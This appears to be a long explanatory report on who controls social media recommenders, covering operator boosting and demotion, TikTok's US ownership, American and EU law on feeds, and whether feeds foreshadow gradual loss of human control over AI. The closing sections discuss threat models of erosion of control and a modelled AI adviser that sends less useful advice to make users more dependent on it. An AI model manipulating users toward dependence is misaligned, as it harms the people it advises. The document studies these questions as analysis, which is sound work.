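Facebook answered the charge that machines were in control by emphasising the part users play. In March 2021 Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, asked "Have the machines really taken over?" in an essay titled *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*. He argued that people shape their own feeds by choosing their friends, the pages they follow and the groups they join, and that the algorithm then orders what those choices have made available. He conceded that the systems were opaque, and said that companies should explain them more openly and give people more control.

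Users and operators both influence feeds, but not equally. Feeds do respond to what people do, and Wirathu had an audience that wanted to hear him, but the operator decides how each reaction affects the ranking. A person who followed Zuckerberg's advice and pressed "angry" to object to a post was in effect asking for more posts like it. They could not have known this, because Facebook did not publish its weights. In 2017 it had told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes", when each counted as much as five likes.

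Clegg's argument has also weakened. It relies on people having chosen the sources of what they see, but much of Facebook's Feed now comes from accounts they have no connection to.

### Boosting and demoting on purpose

Operators can change what their recommenders promote. In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as claims that the Earth is flat. It trained software on human evaluators' ratings of videos. That December, YouTube reported a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. YouTube produced this figure itself and also decided which videos counted as borderline. Still, the result suggests that an operator can greatly reduce the spread of a category of videos within a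 year without banning them or fully understanding the model's other predictions.

Such demotion has become common. TikTok lowers a video's score if it looks like engagement bait or contains excessive gore, according to Fortune (2025). Facebook used similar controls in its emergency measures around the 2020 election. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, it also capped the weight on live video at 60, down from as high as 600. Facebook could lower the weight almost overnight, but it left it high until there was a crisis, even though staff had already linked it to the very rapid spread of several low-quality videos.

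Operators can also promote individual posts. Forbes reported in January 2023 that TikTok's staff used a button to "heat" chosen videos, pushing them into people's feeds until they reached a set number of views. According to an internal document, heated videos made up around 1–2% of daily views. Some employees had used the button for their own accounts or those of people close to them. TikTok said it promoted some videos to vary what people saw and to introduce them to celebrities and new creators.

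The following month Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that Musk had ordered Twitter's engineers to act after his post about the Super Bowl got far fewer views than President Biden's. The engineers multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000, according to the newsletter. Musk denied that Twitter had boosted his posts above normal levels, but many users had noticed his posts filling their feeds.

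If these reports are accurate, a few people inside a company can decide what millions see. A heated video had no label, so a viewer would have assumed it was there because of her interests.

Staff can use these powers only if they can specify which posts to target. Boosting one account is easy, recognising a flat-Earth video is harder, and identifying posts that will make a country more violent in five years is harder still. Operators that replace hand-written rules with learned models, as X has tried to do, may also find it harder to tell which part of the system is causing a problem. They could still demote a category of posts if they could recognise it.

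### Who controls TikTok's American algorithm

A company can also lose control of its recommender to another company. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States, because Congress feared that China's government could use the recommender to influence Americans. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American investors took over the US app. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake and licenses the algorithm to the venture.

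Silver Lake's founding announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, promised that the venture would "retrain, test, and update" the recommender on American users' data and have authority over moderation. The venture's three managing investors are Silver Lake, the Emirati firm MGX and the software company Oracle, which keeps the algorithm in its data centres and helps review the code.

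It is unclear what has happened since. Campaigns & Elections' *Democratic Media Strategists Confront a New Era for TikTok* reported that, about a week after the announcement, a spokesperson said retraining had not started. By 6 March, the venture's top lawyer had told the White House in a letter that it was under way. In July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel cited that letter in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), which concluded that federal employees could use the app on government phones. The opinion's summary says the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but the letter it relies on says only that the venture "is" retraining and updating it. The opinion mentions no independent check.

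Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained in a May letter that the venture had published no timetable and had not said whether it would retrain all or only part of the recommender. He also doubted that reviewing the code would reveal manipulation. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, and a Justice Department official had earlier cited an Oracle estimate that a review would take three years. As with X's published code, even a complete review could miss a bias that the model had learned, and retraining could change what Americans see without any change to the code.

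Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it on its own or block updates that come from ByteDance's technology. This seems to conflict with the promise that the venture will update the algorithm itself. Because the licence is not public, outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate. If Open Terms Archive is right, the American operator can overrule the recommender through moderation but has only limited power to redesign it.

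Just after the takeover, TikTok videos about immigration raids and the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein seemed to stop spreading. Many users suspected the new owners of interfering and blamed Oracle's Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Eight academics compared view counts for more than 100,000 videos, including some about recipes and the Oscars. They found that views had collapsed for every kind of video after a data centre outage and then begun to recover, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). TikTok said it had not changed the algorithm. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the academics, said researchers could detect a massive change, but subtle ones were nearly impossible to find without more data.

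A later audit, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026), looked for a political slant by tracking the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April. The accounts took opposing sides on Trump, on Israel and the Palestinians, or on immigration enforcement. When the researchers pooled all 556,946 hourly records, the gap in reach between the sides appeared to have a probability of less than 1 in 10<sup>140</sup> of arising by chance.

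That number was misleading because it came from treating repeated view counts for the same video as independent evidence, even though a video's views barely change from one hour to the next. When Ibrahim and Girmay counted each account once, the gap disappeared. Posts critical of Trump and posts supporting the Palestinians drew more reactions per view than posts on the other side.

The audit rules out moderate or large suppression among these accounts of videos about Trump and about Israel and the Palestinians, but it had too few videos about immigration enforcement to judge that topic. It did not compare April with the months before the takeover, so it can't show what retraining changed. It also could not detect whether particular posts were demoted. The new owners could still tilt the feed slightly, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice with the data TikTok currently provides.

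## How courts and regulators treat choices made by algorithms

When a recommender shows a teenager a stranger's video, a model has selected it using data on her past behaviour and an aim set by the company's staff. She did not ask for the video, and no employee picked it. Judges still have to decide whose choice it was, because the answer affects whether a government may regulate the feed and whether people can sue the company over what it shows.

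Two American laws matter most here. The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech, and it protects editors who select other people's words as well as writers. In 1974, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what others post there. An operator has the most legal protection if courts treat its feed as its own speech under the First Amendment and as other people's speech under Section 230.

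### The question *Moody* left open

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting large platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan also wrote for the majority that Facebook and YouTube make protected editorial choices when they apply their content standards to their main feeds, even though other people wrote the posts.

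The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", which Kagan set aside in a footnote.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained in a separate opinion why such feeds might be different. Suppose a platform's staff decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate and build software to find them. The software carries out their choice, even if no one checks each deletion. Now suppose they tell an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to work out what is hateful. Barrett doubted that a human being would have made the kind of choice the First Amendment protects. She raised a similar doubt about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

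YouTube's staff are clearly making a choice when they decide to demote flat-Earth videos and train software to recognise them. But if X's model selects a post because it predicts that a user will reply to it and ignore another, it is hard to name a person who chose that post. On Barrett's reasoning, an operator that leaves more of the judgement to a model may weaken its free-speech claim.

### *Anderson v. TikTok*

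Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after trying the "Blackout Challenge", a dangerous stunt that TikTok had recommended to her on its For You page. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, revived the case.

The judges relied on *Moody*, decided eight weeks earlier. They reasoned that if putting together a feed is a platform's own expression, then TikTok's recommendation was TikTok's speech, and Section 230 protects companies only from liability for what other people say. They stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video, and suggested that a search result might be treated differently. They did not decide whether TikTok was to blame for her death.

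The reasoning has a gap, because *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and the For You page may be close to one. Even if the feed is TikTok's own expression, TikTok can still be publishing other people's videos, just as a newspaper that prints a reader's letter makes an editorial choice and also publishes somebody else's words. The Fourth Circuit took roughly this view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). It treated Facebook's ranking as ordinary publishing work and held that Section 230 blocked a suit over the radicalisation of a mass murderer.

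An operator's protection therefore depends partly on where it is sued. Families and states that accuse social media companies of addicting children have mostly challenged the apps' design rather than particular posts. In one group of these cases, Meta tried to appeal before trial. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected the appeal in August 2026 because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

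### What California restricted

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) became law in 2024. It bars an operator from giving an "addictive feed" to anyone it knows to be under 18, unless a parent has given verified consent. A feed meets the definition if it selects or orders other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device, whether or not the feed is addictive.

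Operators must also give parents a tool that limits such feeds to an hour a day by default, and another that sets the child's default feed to an unpersonalised one. From January 2027, operators will have to assess whether each user is a minor.

SB 976's exceptions to its ban still let a teenager search for videos and ask for posts by a particular person, so a feed of the accounts she follows seems to be legal. A list of the app's most-watched videos would probably be legal too, since a company can compile it without knowing anything about her. The law therefore lets operators rank posts by engagement as long as they measure it across all users rather than using her own activity.

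The law addresses one of the four parts of control, taking the choice back, and gives that power to parents. A 17-year-old cannot turn on recommendations without a parent's consent, and gets no new power to avoid them if a parent has consented. The law does not change the recommender's aim or help anyone see how the recommender works.

NetChoice challenged the law as soon as it passed, with limited success. Nelson (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, while one that only gives users what they appear to want "probably is not". The court needed facts about each company's system, which a trade group could not supply on its own. It blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors.

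Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, then filed separate suits in November 2025. The suits went to Edward Davila, the federal judge in San Jose who had heard the first challenge.

### The mirror ruling

On 5 August 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) let California enforce its restrictions on personalised feeds while the case continues. The companies had argued that their feeds carry a message. TikTok said its message was roughly that a video fits its values and that the viewer will find it informative or entertaining. Davila replied that the companies leave it to a predictive model to decide what is interesting. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" that shows users what already seems to interest them.

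The companies pointed out that people design these systems and choose goals such as maximising engagement. Davila did not think that choosing such a goal expresses anything. He adopted a comparison from the hearing, in which the company tells a user "we think ____ is interesting" but leaves the algorithm to fill in the blank. On this view, filling in the blank is the editorial judgement. A company shows someone cat videos because the model predicts that she will watch them, even if its board has no opinion about cats. When a company bans nudity, by contrast, its staff make the judgement themselves.

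Each company also argued that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate. Davila disagreed, reasoning that moderation removes posts before the system picks among the rest for a given user. The steps are less distinct in practice, since TikTok and YouTube also enforce some standards by lowering a video's score within the ranking. But a company can apply such a penalty without knowing who is watching, so SB 976 should not prevent it, and Davila's conclusion still holds.

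The ranking depends both on what users have done and on what the company has decided to count, so a mirror is a poor metaphor for it. In the worked example from X, the weight given to copying a link determined which of two posts came first. Twitter's users also said they preferred a chronological selection of political tweets to the algorithm's, which would be odd if the feed simply reflected their interests.

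That is a good reason to hold the company responsible for its feed, but it does not settle the question Davila had to decide, which was whether the feed expresses an opinion. A supermarket's decision to put sweets beside the till is deliberate and affects what people buy, but few shoppers would take it as a statement about sweets.

One of the ruling's factual premises may not last. Davila described the algorithms as "divorced from any understanding of the underlying content", and quoted a brief saying that they evaluate users without regard to what a post means. But Meta now uses a language model to read Instagram's public posts, so the software does more than reflect users' behaviour. This may not strengthen the company's free-speech claim, though, because it resembles Barrett's second example, in which a model makes the judgement and it is unclear whether any person has.

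### Two laws and one feed

Lawyers had expected that, under American law, a company whose feed is its own expression would lose the protection of Section 230 but gain that of the First Amendment. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that Davila's ruling calls this assumption into question. The table sets out three ways to classify a recommendation and what would follow from each.

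| What the recommendation is | First Amendment protection for the operator | Section 230 protection for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own speech, as in *Anderson* | Yes | No |
| Other people's posts, passed on without comment | Little or none | Probably |
| Something the operator does, but not speech | Little or none | Doubtful, if the suit concerns the design |

An operator has reason to argue that its feed's choices are its own speech when a state regulates it, and that they are not when a grieving parent sues. Its opponents have reason to argue the opposite in each case. California called the feeds "dumb pipes", and Judge Davila accepted the phrase, but that description makes it harder to argue that a company pushed a harmful video at a child.

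The third classification avoids this problem. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that filed a brief on California's side, describes engagement-maximising features as a "content-agnostic" choice that made the companies money and harmed users. On this view, a company can be responsible for what its software selects even if nobody meant the selection to express anything. This also fits the history of Facebook's reaction weights better than the comparison to a mirror does, since staff argued for years over how much each reaction should count and could see the results. But courts have not settled on this classification, and a judge would still have to separate harm caused by the selection from harm caused by the video itself.

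### The appeal

All three companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Davila refused to suspend the law during the appeal because they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September they asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). As of 6 November, the appeal was still pending and TikTok had to comply with the law (Rijo, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, 2026).

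The legal scholar Clay Calvert argues against the ruling in detail in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026). He says programmers make an editorial choice when they build an algorithm to show people speech that will interest them. He objects most to Davila's claim that moderation is expressive because it has a "moral valence" that personalisation lacks. This is a good objection, because a magazine editor who picks the funniest cartoons makes no moral judgement, yet the First Amendment surely protects the selection. However, Davila could drop the moral test and keep his main point, because TikTok's staff, unlike the editor choosing cartoons, have no opinion about the cat video.

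Calvert also notes Kagan's remark that platforms' content standards "show up" in their main feeds, so the feeds mix value judgements with guesses about what users want. Davila answers that one expressive element does not make the whole feed expressive. *Moody* does not settle this dispute, since the Court said it was not dealing with feeds that ignore content standards altogether, and none of these three feeds ignores them altogether.

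A group of law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, also supports the companies. They argue that the First Amendment covers judgements about "whether individual messages fit together in a specific compilation", according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026).

Other critics rely on the rights of teenagers. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two other organisations argue that the law stops young people from using tools that help them find speech and be heard. Davila had rejected a similar argument because minors can still search for anything on the platform. Search works well when a teenager knows what she wants, such as how to fix a puncture, but it is less useful for finding a kind of music she has never heard of among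 the more than 7 billion videos that TikTok says Americans uploaded in 2025. The burden on her is real but limited, since the law removes no videos and a parent can lift the restriction.

MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California's brief emphasises harm, calling personalised feeds "habit-forming" and "addictive" and saying they hurt children in many ways. Evidence of harm would matter a great deal if the Ninth Circuit decided that a feed is speech, though it does not help settle that question. Because Nelson rejected the argument that the Act as a whole singles out speech for its content, judges would probably ask whether the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule in the same Act that makes minors' accounts private by default has already passed that test, so the companies could lose even if the court decided that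 feeds are speech.

Nobody has yet shown what the law does for teenagers. Meta says the law would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Meta has a motive to exaggerate, but people spend most of their time on Instagram watching recommended videos, so the change could be large for a teenager whose parents refuse consent. The one-hour limit may matter less on TikTok, where under-18 accounts already have a 60-minute default.

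The restriction's effect depends largely on how many parents consent. SB 976 originally required companies to publish that figure every year, but Davila blocked the requirement in the first case and California did not appeal. The figure would have been the easiest way for the state to find out whether the restriction, which remains, has any effect.

### Europe's duties on operators

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts duties on the company that runs the recommender, regardless of who or what picked a given post, so it largely avoids the American argument about whose speech a feed is. The strictest duties have applied since August 2023 to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine those companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

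| Articles | What the operator must do | Part of control, and who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main ranking parameters in plain language, including why some matter more than others | Sight, for users |
| 40 | Give approved researchers data for studying risks to society (largest platforms only) | Sight, for researchers |
| 17 and 20 | Give reasons for removing or demoting a post that breaks the rules, and let its author complain | Some power to overrule, for people who post |
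| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to elections, children and mental health (largest platforms only) | Influence over the aim, for the Commission |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling (largest platforms only) | Taking the choice back, for users |

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems, but not to disclose the weights or the code. A user who reads that TikTok considers likes, shares and viewing time learns what kind of system it is, but not why it showed her a diet video after one about bicycles. Weights like the ones X has published would not explain that either.

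Researchers could learn more with good data, and the Commission has taken some action to enforce their access to it. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, for its paid blue checkmarks, and for its poor archive of advertisements. In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X to cover the risks of X's recommender, including the planned switch to one based on Grok. The Commission can demand internal documents, so it can learn much more about the recommender than anyone who reads only the public code.

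The right to complain about demotion would help an author whose posts had quietly stopped reaching new readers only if the platform had demoted the posts for breaking a rule, not if its algorithm had merely predicted that few people would engage with them.

The annual risk assessment is the only one of these duties that covers what a recommender is designed to optimize. But operators write the assessments themselves and hire the outside auditors who check them. A company that has run an experiment on the harm its ranking causes knows far more about that harm than the auditor does. The duty is therefore effective only to the extent that the Commission is willing to challenge the company's answers.

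### The Dutch case over feed choice

A feed without profiling does not have to be chronological. When TikTok introduced one in Europe in 2023, it replaced personal recommendations with videos popular in the user's area and around the world. As under SB 976, the operator may still favor posts that get more engagement, as long as it does not use the individual user's record.

The option of a feed without profiling is also of little use if it does not last. Meta offered such feeds on Facebook and Instagram, but people who chose one were back on the profiled feed when they reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this shortly before a national election.

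In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group. It treated the automatic return to the profiled feed as a "dark pattern", a design that undermines users' ability to choose freely, which the Act prohibits. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it, or pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the Commission, not national courts, should handle such disputes.

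The order covered only Dutch users, and its maximum penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size. But it corrected a real defect, because a setting that resets every day makes a person refuse the same feed hundreds of times a year. The order probably matters most to people who already want to stop using the algorithmic feed. Many others never change the default, including many who say they would prefer a chronological feed, and the Act lets platforms keep profiling as the default for adults.

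### The Commission and addictive design

The Commission's case against TikTok goes further because it concerns the default feed itself. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the Act, objecting to its combination of endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. The Commission said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features affect users' well-being and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night. It also found TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss.

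Its suggested remedies included gradually turning off endless scrolling, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender. TikTok called the findings false and said it would contest them. A preliminary finding does not oblige a company to change anything, and TikTok could reply to the evidence before any final decision.

If the Commission enforced such a demand, it would change what TikTok's recommender may optimize for, which none of the American cases seeks to do. It would also face the problem, described earlier, of measuring what people want, because a rule that only cut viewing time would not distinguish compulsive viewing from enjoyable viewing.

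The Commission has already forced one change to how TikTok encourages viewing. In 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave people in France and Spain points for watching videos. They could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU within months and made a binding promise not to bring it back. But the scheme was an optional extra in two countries, and dropping it cost TikTok much less than redesigning the For You page would.

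## Whether feeds foreshadow a loss of human control over AI

Courts and regulators treat the feed as a product that the law can require a company to change. Some writers on AI risk see it as an early stage of a process that is much harder to reverse, in which people let AI make one kind of choice after another until they no longer control the things they care about.

### The "first contact" claim

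Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) made the best-known version of this comparison in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay for the New York Times. They called social media "the first contact between A.I. and humanity" and wrote that humanity had lost. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group that criticises the incentives behind social media.

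In their view, the AI behind feeds was primitive and only selected posts that people had written, but because it selected for reactions and engagement, it increased polarisation, damaged mental health and "unraveled democracy". They say everyone now knows about these harms, yet society has not dealt with them because too many institutions have become entangled with social media. They call large language models, which can write as well as select, the "second contact", and want people to act before society depends on these models.

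The comparison reached a large audience. Harris and Raskin had given a talk on the same theme two weeks earlier. *The AI Dilemma*, the Center for Humane Technology's page about the talk, reports that the talk received 3.6 million views and informed briefings to state governors.

The experiments described earlier do not show a defeat on this scale, since changing people's feeds affected polarisation only slightly or not at all. The essay's main example is that Americans can no longer agree on who won elections. But in 2020 the losing candidate was also telling them that he had won, and Facebook's algorithm probably showed people less untrustworthy news that autumn than a chronological feed would have.

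The claim about entanglement is more plausible. Publishers and political parties did come to rely on feeds for an audience, so they have reason to fear sudden changes. But since Harari and colleagues wrote, the strictest European duties have taken effect and California has restricted personalised feeds for minors, so it is no longer true that nobody has tried to address the problem. Two other obstacles, the money at stake and American free-speech law, are also much better documented than entanglement.

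A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Companies gave recommenders to billions of people before anyone knew their effects, and researchers still disagree about them more than a decade later. If AI companies do the same with a more powerful technology, people may again learn how it affects them only after building habits around it.

### Many small handovers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give recommenders a much smaller part in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title is their name for the hypothesis that people could lose influence over society through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover.

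They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but mostly because these systems need people. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the shopper has wages to spend. A government that lives on its workers' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would need people less and would lose much of their reason to look after them.

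Recommenders are only a minor early example in this account. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that people had delegated "some small amount of choices" in the economy to software for product recommendation, trading and logistics, but that individual humans still made most economic decisions. They see a closer precedent in culture, where people who make videos already cater to the "tastes" of recommendation algorithms. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that artists may one day cater to AI in the same way, if AI systems make up much of their audience.

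The companies that run feeds still need people, so feeds lack the feature that worries these researchers most. Meta can sell advertisements only if people look at its apps and have money to spend, so a feed that drove everyone away would ruin the company. This dependence protects people only weakly, since they may keep returning to a feed that gives them almost nothing of value. The protection would disappear in an economy where AI systems did both the work and the buying.

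*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mostly about national security, describes a similar process called erosion of control. In this account, companies first use AI to write emails, then to run projects, and later to supervise whole departments and supply chains. Managers who insist on checking everything fall behind competitors who don't. Eventually people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. People give up authority without intending to, through a series of "small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money.

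The history of Facebook's feed resembles the first part of this story. Each step, from the first learned model to the AI agents that now test ranking changes, made sense to the people who took it, and no step was a decision to give up control.

### The argument in five premises

These writers disagree about how much feeds matter, but they make much the same argument. It has five premises, and the list compares each one with the track record of feeds.

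1. **Delegation is convenient.** Feeds support this, since a recommender saves people from sorting through more posts than they could read. But the choice often suited the operator more than the user, and many people who say they would prefer chronological order seem to have stayed with the default.
2. **The system's aim is a proxy for what people want.** The evidence for this is strong. Twitter's algorithm chose political tweets that users wanted less than the ones a chronological feed would have shown them. Companies can improve their proxies, however, as Facebook did when it trained its Reels ranking on survey answers.
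3. **Competition punishes anyone who holds back.** Meta copied TikTok's format, and people who lost the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 spent more time on rival apps. But restraint is sometimes free. Facebook's users were just as active after it stopped counting angry reactions.
4. **Dependence grows with use.** There is little direct evidence about users, because nobody outside the companies has tracked their reliance over several years. There is better evidence about publishers and politicians, some of whom changed what they posted to suit the feed.
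5. **Reversal becomes costly.** This is partly true for users, who may find that their friends have stopped posting, or that they still follow accounts the algorithm led them to. For operators, the main cost is lost revenue.

If all five premises hold, people can lose control of a choice without ever deciding to give it up.

Many experts take the premise about competition seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Competition between AI developers or states tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave it, on average, a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These figures are opinions about a race to build powerful AI, and the rivalry between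 Meta and TikTok over viewing time is much milder. Meta could have lost some of that time without going out of business.

Oberman adds a reason to expect dependence to grow: an adviser may gain by encouraging it. In the model, the user gives the AI adviser approval in each round, and gives more when relying on it more. In one example, the adviser can send a slightly less useful message that lowers its approval by 0.1 points but makes the user more reliant, which raises its approval by 0.01 points in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. The adviser gains from sending the message only if the relationship lasts at least 16 rounds, at which point the later gains add up to about 0.102 points. Over 15 rounds, they add up to about 0.097.

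The adviser has the same goal in both cases and behaves differently only because the relationship is longer. The numbers are invented, but a company that trains a recommender to bring people back over months or years, as Kuaishou has done, creates a similar incentive.

The argument must also show that people will go on from handing over minor choices to handing over important ones, a step missing from the list. Feeds provide little evidence of that. Billions of people now use them, but still mainly to choose what to watch or read next. Kulveit and colleagues expect one handover to lead to others, because companies that profit from AI will use their money to influence politics and culture. Meta, TikTok and Google did sue to stop California from restricting their feeds, but tobacco companies also fought regulation for decades, so this kind of resistance doesn't depend on AI.

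### Whether users handed anything over

One objection is that people who delegate a task normally know they are doing it. A TikTok user may not realise that software is choosing videos for her based on how long she pauses.

The journalist Kevin Roose uses the term "machine drift" for this unconscious handing of more and more decisions to machines, according to *Do algorithms spell doom for humanity*, the Ethics Centre's account of a talk he gave. Someone who accepts this idea can reply that the argument does not require people to know what they are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think control will erode precisely because nobody decides to give it up.

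That is a fair reply, but if users never noticed the handover, feeds are evidence that people can lose a choice without noticing, not that they would knowingly let a machine make a choice they cared about.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a person delegates only if she bases a consequential decision on what an AI system tells her, with little checking, comparison or thought of her own. Asking a chatbot about a symptom is not necessarily delegation, but deciding not to see a doctor because of its answer may be. Little of what happens on a feed meets this standard, since not much depends on which cooking video someone watches. Deciding how to vote based on what a feed has shown would be an exception.

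Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno admit that they cannot show how common such delegation is, even with chatbots. Most studies have asked people what they would do or have done, rather than observing their decisions. Older research on automation found that people sometimes rely on machines too much and sometimes reject them after seeing them make a mistake. There is not yet good evidence from feeds or chatbots that people in general hand important decisions to AI when they have a real choice.

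### Feeds and personal autonomy

Philosophers have asked whether feeds reduce personal autonomy, which is roughly a person's ability to make her own choices and shape her own life. Users might lose some of this autonomy even if they never delegated any decisions.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, gives the example of Alice, who opens an app one evening and sees photos of her friends at parties. She starts to feel that she stays home too much. The app then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two for a band she only vaguely likes. The algorithm has learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements in the evening after seeing photos like these.

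On the usual philosophical accounts, manipulation requires an intention, so the app manipulated Alice only if someone had the relevant intention, and it is hard to find anyone who did. No employee planned her evening. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, and the idea that an algorithm has them is highly controversial. Graff therefore compares the operator to a housing company whose building collapses on its tenants through neglect. The company did not mean to hurt them, but it is at fault because it exposed them to a risk it could have foreseen and avoided.

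Graff holds that an autonomous person must be able to act for good reasons, and that her choices must fit her longer-term plans often enough. False news can prevent people from acting for good reasons. Alice's problem is different. A concert is a good way to spend an evening, but she had planned to spend her free evenings learning French. Missing one evening hardly matters, but if the app reaches her in the same mood week after week, she may never learn French and may eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who wants to.

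Some of this may be technically possible already. According to a document leaked in 2017, Facebook could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". The company denied using this information to target advertisements.

Other philosophers object that people often fall short of full autonomy anyway. For example, a text from a friend could have reached Alice in the same mood. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that creating the risk is enough to make a company blameworthy. Someone who exposes workers to asbestos does wrong even if nobody can prove the exposure caused a particular worker's cancer.

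The comparison with asbestos also shows what evidence is missing. Doctors know that asbestos raises the rate of cancer in a population, but nobody has shown that feeds make people's choices fit their plans less well than they otherwise would. The closest evidence is that an older version of X's algorithm boosted values that did not match those of its users. Graff offers the examples as illustrations and leaves a fuller review of the evidence for later work.

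*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) argues that recommenders may limit autonomy by deceiving or manipulating people, reshaping their identity, and weakening their knowledge and critical thinking. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) develops the point about identity, arguing that recommenders influence who people are as well as what they do.

But Bonicalzi and colleagues also believe that recommenders can support autonomy. People have limited time and attention, so they may find it easier to choose what suits their goals when software has filtered out irrelevant options. They also warn against comparing users with an imaginary person free of outside influence, since Alice's friends and family were shaping her tastes long before she had an account.

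Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous. A website that tries to trick its visitors violates that right even if none of them is fooled. The distinction makes the complaint against operators easier to defend, because critics do not have to measure the harm first. It does not help much with predictions about AI, since a company can treat its users badly without causing them to lose control of anything important.

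### Narrow systems with an off switch

A recommender can only select and rank posts. It cannot copy itself to another computer or resist being shut down, and many warnings about losing control of AI concern systems that might do such things. A sceptic could reasonably say that we can learn almost nothing about those systems from feeds.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to answer the sceptic. It defines control as the ability to set goals one could plausibly reach and then reach them reliably. On this definition, control is about getting what one wants, whether or not one commands a machine. To stay in control, a person has to sense what is happening around her, decide what to do, and act. A feed can interfere with sensing because it filters what reaches her. For example, a voter looking for the candidate closest to her views may choose badly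 if her feed leaves out half of what she needs to know.

Loss of control does not require intelligent or ambitious software. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time.

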